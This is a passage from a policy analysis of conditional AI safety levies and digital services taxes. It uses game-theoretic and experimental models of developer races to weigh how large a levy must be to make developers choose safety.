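| United Kingdom | 2% | In force, raised $1.25 billion in 2025 |
| France | 3% | In force, raised $875 million in 2025 |
| Italy | 3% | In force, raised $720 million in 2025 |
| European Union | 3% | Proposed |

In June 2026 Trump threatened an immediate 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax, regardless of its trade agreements (CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026)). By early December he did not appear to have carried out the threat against any country that already had one.

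Trump has also lost one of his quickest ways to impose tariffs. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) notes that in February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under emergency powers. He replaced them using a law that allows tariffs for only 150 days. Section 301 has no such limit but requires an investigation first.

The US administration has been willing to investigate its trading partners. In July it announced an investigation of the European Union over fines on American technology companies, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). In November the US trade office ruled under Section 301 that 14 economies had burdened US commerce (USTR, 2026). The ruling concerned excess factory capacity, but a case over a tax would follow the same procedure.

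European leaders are nevertheless considering an EU-wide tax. On 21 November António Costa, who chairs their summits, proposed a 3% levy to help fund the EU's 2028–2034 budget, replacing a disputed tax on companies generally (Euronews' *EU budget* (2026)). It would cover companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million from digital activities in the EU. Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026) lists what would be taxed as online advertising, digital intermediation services and user data. A developer that sold only tokens and subscriptions would therefore seem to owe nothing.

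After a summit on 26 November, Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times, *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts*, 2026), but every member state has to agree. *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* (Kitson, 2026) reports that France, Italy, Spain and Denmark back digital taxes, while Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. The US State Department has rejected the idea. The proposal is not law, and Costa's plan would bring the detailed directive back for discussion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034*, 2026).

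A foreign AI safety levy would probably face the same hostility. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a coalition of countries would be harder to intimidate than one acting alone, and point out that the EU passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. But those laws needed only a qualified majority of member states. An EU tax would need unanimity, so a threat that frightened a single government could stop it.

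### A levy at home and a levy abroad

A country where a developer has only customers can tax only a small part of the developer's sales. Suppose a developer with $68 billion in yearly revenue would have to spend $300 million a year, including the cost of delays, to meet a safety condition, and that every country charges a levy of 2% on sales.

| Who charges | Sales covered | Levy | Cheaper choice for the developer |
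|---|---|---|---|
| One country with 4% of sales | $2.7 billion | $54 million | Pay |
| A coalition with 30% of sales | $20.4 billion | $408 million | Meet the condition |
| The home country, on worldwide sales | $68 billion | $1.36 billion | Meet the condition |

The single country would have to charge more than 11% to change the developer's decision, and at that rate the developer might raise its prices sharply or leave. The coalition succeeds only if its members accept the same test. If each member had its own test, the developer would compare the cost of each one with a single country's levy and might fail them all.

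The home country can also send examiners into the company, apply the levy to internal models and charge for training wherever it happens. It doesn't have to fear retaliation from its own trade office. Moving the headquarters abroad would be difficult for an American developer, because US tax law generally still treats a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent. A levy could use the same rule.

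A levy by the home country can charge foreign developers only on what they sell there. An American levy would cover OpenAI's sales in Brazil but not DeepSeek's. How much DeepSeek would gain from this depends on how closely the two compete. The United States has the strongest reason not to burden its own developers, since it gets most of the tax revenue and jobs they create, while an accident could harm people anywhere.

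If both the home country and a trading partner charged a levy, a developer that failed the test would owe money twice on the same sales. The home country could give credit for levies paid abroad, as it does for foreign profit taxes, but it would then lose revenue to other governments. American objections to digital services taxes already include this complaint. Governments could more easily agree to recognise each other's safety tests, because a developer that passed would owe nothing in either place.

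## Models of a race between developers

A developer that takes care in a race often loses more by giving up its lead than by paying for the safety work, so a levy may have to be several times the price of that work to change what developers do. In most formal models, competition makes developers less careful, but the models differ on whether more expensive computing power would help. A levy that covers only some competitors can make a careless rival more likely to win.

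### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. Each can be careful, at a cost of 5, or fast, at no extra cost. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. A fast developer beats a careful one 70% of the time. On average, a developer earns:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 45 | 25 |
| It is fast | 70 | 50 |

Going fast earns a developer 25 more whatever its rival does, so two developers that want only money will both go fast.

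Now suppose each fast developer owes a levy of 10. Going fast still earns it 60 against a careful rival and 40 against a fast one, more than the 45 and 25 it would earn by being careful. Both therefore go fast, and the government collects 20. Any levy below 25 likewise raises revenue without changing what the developers do. At 25 a developer earns the same either way, and above 25 both choose care and the government collects nothing.

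Only 5 of that 25 pays for the care itself. The other 20 makes up for a 20-point drop in the chance of winning a prize of 100:

smallest effective levy = cost of care + (lost chance of winning × prize)

A government that looked only at safety budgets would set the levy a little above 5, and both developers would pay it and remain careless. It could do better by choosing a condition that takes less time to meet. If care reduced a developer's chance of winning by 2 percentage points instead of 20, a levy of 7 would be enough to make care worthwhile.

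These figures assume that a fast developer pays whether it wins or loses, but a levy on revenue falls mainly on the winner. If only the winner pays, the levy has to reach about 36 to deter a developer from going fast when its rival is careful, and 50 when its rival is fast. If the levy is between those figures, each developer will take care only if it expects the other to.

### Charging only one of them

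Suppose a government charges developer A a levy of 30 for going fast but cannot charge developer B, which is based abroad. A now earns 25 by being careful and 20 by going fast and paying the levy, so it chooses to be careful, while B stays fast. The levy lowers the chance that a fast developer wins from 100% to 70%, but it raises B's chance of winning from 50% to 70%.

People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about the levy. It probably helps from the point of view of someone who fears accidents. If a careless winner causes a catastrophe 10% of the time and a careful one 2%, the levy lowers the risk from 10% to 7.6%. But it also makes it much more likely that B's government will control the most powerful AI, which is what other people mainly fear. The levy makes a careless win 30 percentage points less likely and a win by B 20 points more likely, so someone with both fears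 should support it only if a careless win is more than two-thirds as bad as a win by B.

The levy can even increase the risk of accidents if B is more reckless than A. Suppose a fast A would cause a catastrophe 4% of the time, a careful A 2% and a fast B 10%. The overall risk then rises from 7% to 7.6%.

### How rivalry erodes care

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any safety level s from 0 to 1. A team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its project then succeeds with probability s or ends in disaster. A team's enmity, e, measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

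If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each of the n teams chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With μ at 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams have only half as much enmity, both choose complete safety.

In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own capabilities. For two fully hostile teams, this knowledge raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning. A levy's certifier might have a similar effect if it published detailed test scores.

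A small levy can help in this model if it falls as a team takes more precautions. Suppose a successful project is worth 1, and a team owes 0.1 if it takes no precautions, 0.05 if it takes half of them, and nothing if it takes them all. Each of the two uninformed teams would raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster would fall to 40%. The cutoff of 25 in the simpler game is therefore partly a result of its all-or-nothing choice, though a sliding scale requires a more precise test of how many precautions a team takes.

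### When dearer computing power makes AI less safe

A tax on compute raises the cost of safety research as well as the cost of speed. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between the two. A developer's performance determines its chance of winning. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are

odds = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^−θ

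where performance = B × (performance compute)^β. A and B measure how productive the developer is, α and β show how quickly more compute improves safety and performance, and θ shows how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

If the developers are identical, a higher compute price makes disaster less likely only when θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the cutoff is 1. A developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and a tax leads it to halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, its chance of avoiding disaster rises to 85%, because the weaker model is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, the chance falls to 77%, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of a weaker model.

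Designers of a compute tax have no established value of θ to use. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. The patterns they report held in every case they tried, but they solved the model numerically for selected values, so the patterns are not proven in general.

In the model, helping one developer can backfire too. A modest subsidy may lead its rivals to cut corners to keep up, while an enormous one puts the developer so far ahead that it can be careful. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen writes that taxes or discounts that depend on conduct, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better than simply changing prices. The model contains no audits, so this is a judgement rather than a result, but the reasoning is sound because a developer that passes would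 pay the ordinary price for its safety research, whatever θ is.

### Penalties that suppress useful work

Penalties can also be too strong. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simulates a population of teams that copy whichever strategy earns most. In its race, taken from *To regulate or not* (2019), safe teams pay a cost at every step, while unsafe teams pay nothing and move faster. An unsafe team that wins may suffer a disaster that destroys all its gains.

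If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast, there are three possibilities:

| Chance of disaster for a team that always skips precautions | What teams do without incentives | What is best for the teams as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take precautions |
| 33% to 78% | Skip them | Take precautions |
| Below 33% | Skip them | Skip them |

Han and colleagues then let safe teams punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, or reward other safe teams by speeding them up. Either action also slows the team that takes it. At medium risk, punishment usually reduces unsafe conduct at least as well as rewards do. At low risk, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses fast work that would have left the teams better off. Rewards do not have this effect. The researchers therefore prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it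 is clearly high.

The model's case against penalties is weaker for frontier AI, because its disasters hurt only the team that took the risk. If a disaster also did outsiders harm worth ten times the prize, skipping precautions would be best for everyone only when the chance of disaster was below about 3%, rather than 33%.

The simulations also suggest that a levy on current sales would do little in a short race. In the standard example, the final prize is worth an average of 100 per round, while the whole market for existing products yields only 4. The results hold even if unsafe teams sometimes get caught and lose everything they earned in that round. Slowing a team down does work, because it reduces the team's chance of winning the prize.

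*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version of the model, which punishes only teams that promise to be safe and then break the promise. This reduces unsafe conduct at medium risk without suppressing useful work at low risk. Teams have a reason to promise because many others will be safe only with a partner that has also promised. Under this rule, a frontier developer that made no promise would escape punishment, however much it harmed the public. A conditional levy could prevent this by charging developers that refuse to commit as well as those that break their commitments.

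### Racing towards a loss

It may seem odd that developers would race towards a disaster that would ruin them too. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, offers an explanation based on a leader and a follower. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, sets out the two thresholds in Tan's model. Launching first is better than following once the technology is worth more than

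I / ((1 − 2S) × π)

but launching is profitable on average only when it is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / ((1 − S) × π)

In these formulas, I is the cost of launching, S is the follower's share of the value, π is the chance the system is safe, and D is the damage each developer suffers if it isn't. D does not appear in the first formula because a developer suffers the damage whether it leads or follows.

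If I is 10, S is 25%, π is 80% and D is 100, the developers start to race when the technology is worth 25, although launching it loses money on average until it is worth 50. A levy of 10 on whoever launches first would raise the threshold for racing to 50. The levy deters racing when the fear of disaster does not, because only the leader pays the levy.

Kapelko proposes a different charge, a fee on deals in which labs share data and compute. A public matchmaker would help arrange the deals, collect the fees, and spend them on alignment research. Each fee would reflect how much danger the deal adds by speeding up progress. Kapelko shows that the scheme works only if little of the funded research also makes AI more capable. If too much does, each deal speeds up the race more than it improves safety. A levy that pays for safety research could have the same problem.

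Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that firms may race for something with a negative expected value. In their model, this happens when the number of competitors passes a critical point. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but it increases the danger on one side of that point and reduces it on the other. With few competitors, richer firms may spend more on safety. Dziuda says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that the answer "isn't always to tax or restrict resources". This result, like the work of Jensen and colleagues, is a reason to be wary of an unconditional compute tax.

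### How large a levy would have to be in a fast race

Gan models three racing labs, starting from a scenario in which AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the labs followed a common rule on research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. These figures depend on the assumed scenario and are not forecasts.

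In the model, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a lab's expected payoff. About 0.25 percentage points of this comes from getting the money sooner, and the rest from better odds of beating the other labs. To slow the labs to the common pace, a levy would have to take about 2.7% of the expected payoff for every month gained. For a lab that expected $500 billion, this is more than $13 billion for each month gained. By comparison, a 2% levy on revenue of $68 billion would take $1.36 billion a year.

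A levy that rewards safety spending would have a smaller effect. In Gan's model, when every lab must put 25% of its compute into safety instead of 5%, the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, the most they can. They take that compute from serving customers, because the model doesn't count customers' payments. The risk still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but the faster race cancels part of the benefit. The condition would therefore work better if it also limited how fast a developer could train stronger models.

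### How people play a race

The people who run developers may not behave like the players in these models. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 participants playing online in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front when it ended won 100 points.

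Winners who had made unsafe choices could lose all their earnings. For those who had been unsafe in every round, the chance of this was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group. Players in the 60% and 90% groups made unsafe choices about equally often. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers had measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either.

Their rivals' conduct mattered more. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These patterns are associations that the researchers looked for only after their original predictions had failed, so they need another test.

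The experiment suggests that raising an already large penalty may achieve less than assuring each developer that its rivals are being careful. A levy might provide that assurance if it covered every developer and the certifier published who had passed. But the experiment did not include a levy. Players faced a possible loss at the end of the race, and a guaranteed charge after each unsafe round might have influenced them more. The participants were also ordinary people making decisions alone, not companies with boards and lawyers.

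*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier language models played the same game with more extreme strategies than people did. The models are therefore a poor substitute for human players in testing a levy.

### Whether a levy would lose the race

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that taxing compute would not slow AI worldwide because investment would go abroad. It names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as places that already attract data centres. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* endorses the economist Brian Albrecht's concern that such a tax would hold back everything that uses AI, and quotes a Brookings study that compares a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution.

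Both object to an unconditional tax, but the same objection can be made to a conditional levy on the grounds of lost time instead of lost money. In the game, a levy that makes only A careful lowers A's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and a careless developer still wins 70% of the time. That winner might then set the rules for everyone else, and its government might have no interest in safety. A country could repeal a mistaken levy but might never recover the lead. A lower rate doesn't solve this, because A would then stay careless and also have less money than B.

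The strength of this argument depends on how close the race is. If A would beat B 95% of the time by going fast and 90% of the time by being careful, being careful lowers A's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, and reduces the chance of a careless winner from 100% to 10%. A levy is therefore safest for a country whose developers are well ahead. If A's main rivals are in the same country, the levy covers them too, so none of these developers falls behind the others by being careful.

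Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would replace the levy with rewards, which they claim can promote safety without penalising capability. The game can test this if B is abroad, fast and outside the scheme:

| Policy for A | A's choice | A earns | Chance of a careless winner | Chance that B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fast | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Levy of 20 on going fast | Fast | 30 | 100% | 50% |
| Levy of 30 on going fast | Careful | 25 | 70% | 70% |
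| Credit for 25% of the cost of care | Fast | 50 | 100% | 50% |
| Reward of 30 for care | Careful | 55 | 70% | 70% |

The claim holds for profit. With a reward of 30, A earns more by being careful than it did before, and going fast would still earn it 50. But B is as likely to win with the reward as with the levy, because A is equally slow under both. The reward is also expensive, since the government would pay out 60 for every prize of 100 if both developers were in the scheme. An ordinary credit costs much less but changes nothing here, since 25% of the cost of care is only 1.25.

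The claim works better for precautions that cost money but take no time. If care did not slow A, any reward above 5 would be enough and B's chance would stay at 50%. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel hope that winning the race will come to mean deploying systems that are demonstrably secure as well as powerful. If customers insisted on such systems, care could even improve A's chances. The competitiveness objection is therefore stronger against conditions that require waiting, such as a long test before release, than against those a developer can meet by hiring more people.

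### What a levy adds to voluntary restraint

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A developer that cared only about the prize would not do this without a levy or a binding agreement, so the game leaves out something that matters to at least one company.

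The delay may have had little effect on the race as a whole. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued, and the announcement did not bind its rivals. A growing supply of compute can also offset part of a slowdown. In Gan's model, if labs halve their research share, the 18 months become only about 22, because the labs reach each later stage with more compute.

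Models differ on whether rivals would slow down if one company did. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's baseline model, rivals do not respond to a small act of restraint and slow down only partly after a large one. Gan also notes that the six companies' audit agreement with the White House sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

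*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without government intervention. In the model, society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate, and a firm that gets ahead of it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the danger is low, but racing is no longer stable if the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

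A levy could be most useful in that middle case. It might not need to outweigh the whole prize if it could convince each firm that the other would hold back. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. This supports a waiver condition that covers internal models. Their result seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that information increases danger, but the teams in that model choose a level of safety once and cannot react to what others do. Real developers watch each other for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide.

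A weak levy could make matters worse if some developers are already more cautious than others. Suppose A values being careful at 15 for reasons unrelated to money, while B wants only the prize. A levy of 12 on both would persuade A to be careful, but B would pay it and stay fast. B's chance of winning would rise to 70%, the same as if the government had charged only A.

### Who would pay and who might be shut out

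A large developer would probably pay a levy of a few per cent rather than give up its lead. Ignoring the direct cost of care, it will pay if winning is worth more than the levy divided by the reduction in its chance of winning from taking care. Suppose the levy is $1.36 billion. If care lowers the developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it will pay whenever winning is worth more than $6.8 billion, which is surely the case for a company with $68 billion in yearly sales. If care lowers that chance by only one point, winning would have to be worth more than $136 billion for the developer to pay. A levy of this size could persuade a developer to improve its monitoring or allow an outside test that takes a few days, but it would be unlikely to persuade one to accept a six-month delay.

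For smaller developers, the cost of meeting the condition could be the larger problem. Suppose any company would have to spend $300 million a year to meet it. The developer with $68 billion in revenue would spend 0.4% of its revenue to avoid a 2% levy. A start-up with $1 billion in revenue would have to spend 30%, so it would pay the $20 million levy instead and leave its model untested. The start-up would survive, but the levy would take a larger share of its revenue than the safety costs take of the big company's. A fixed levy of $200 million would take a fifth of the start-up's revenue and might force it to close.

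ITIF warns that higher AI costs hurt smaller firms most. Han and colleagues note in their work on voluntary commitments that heavy regulation can leave a market to a few large firms. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect that government limits on AI would mainly protect established companies. Those companies would have an obvious reason to favor a waiver condition that only they could afford to meet.

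Fewer competitors might nevertheless mean a safer race. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 75% with three. Armstrong and colleagues usually find the same pattern, but adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With more teams, a weak and desperate one is less likely to win.

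These results are a poor reason to let a levy drive companies out. Gan leaves out what customers gain from competition, and a surviving developer without rivals might raise prices instead of taking more care. The law could reduce the burden on small companies by matching the tests to what a model can do. A start-up with a modest model would need only an inexpensive test, while one with a model as dangerous as the leader's would have to meet the same standard, perhaps with public help to pay for the testing.
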